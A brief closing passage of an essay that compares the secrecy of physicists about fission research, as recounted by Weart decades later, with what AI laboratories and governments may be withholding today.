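The hardest explanation to check will be that the secrecy is itself hidden. Weart's account of the physicists' efforts to keep fission research secret appeared more than 35 years later. Researchers may have to wait as long for a full account of what AI laboratories and the government are withholding now.
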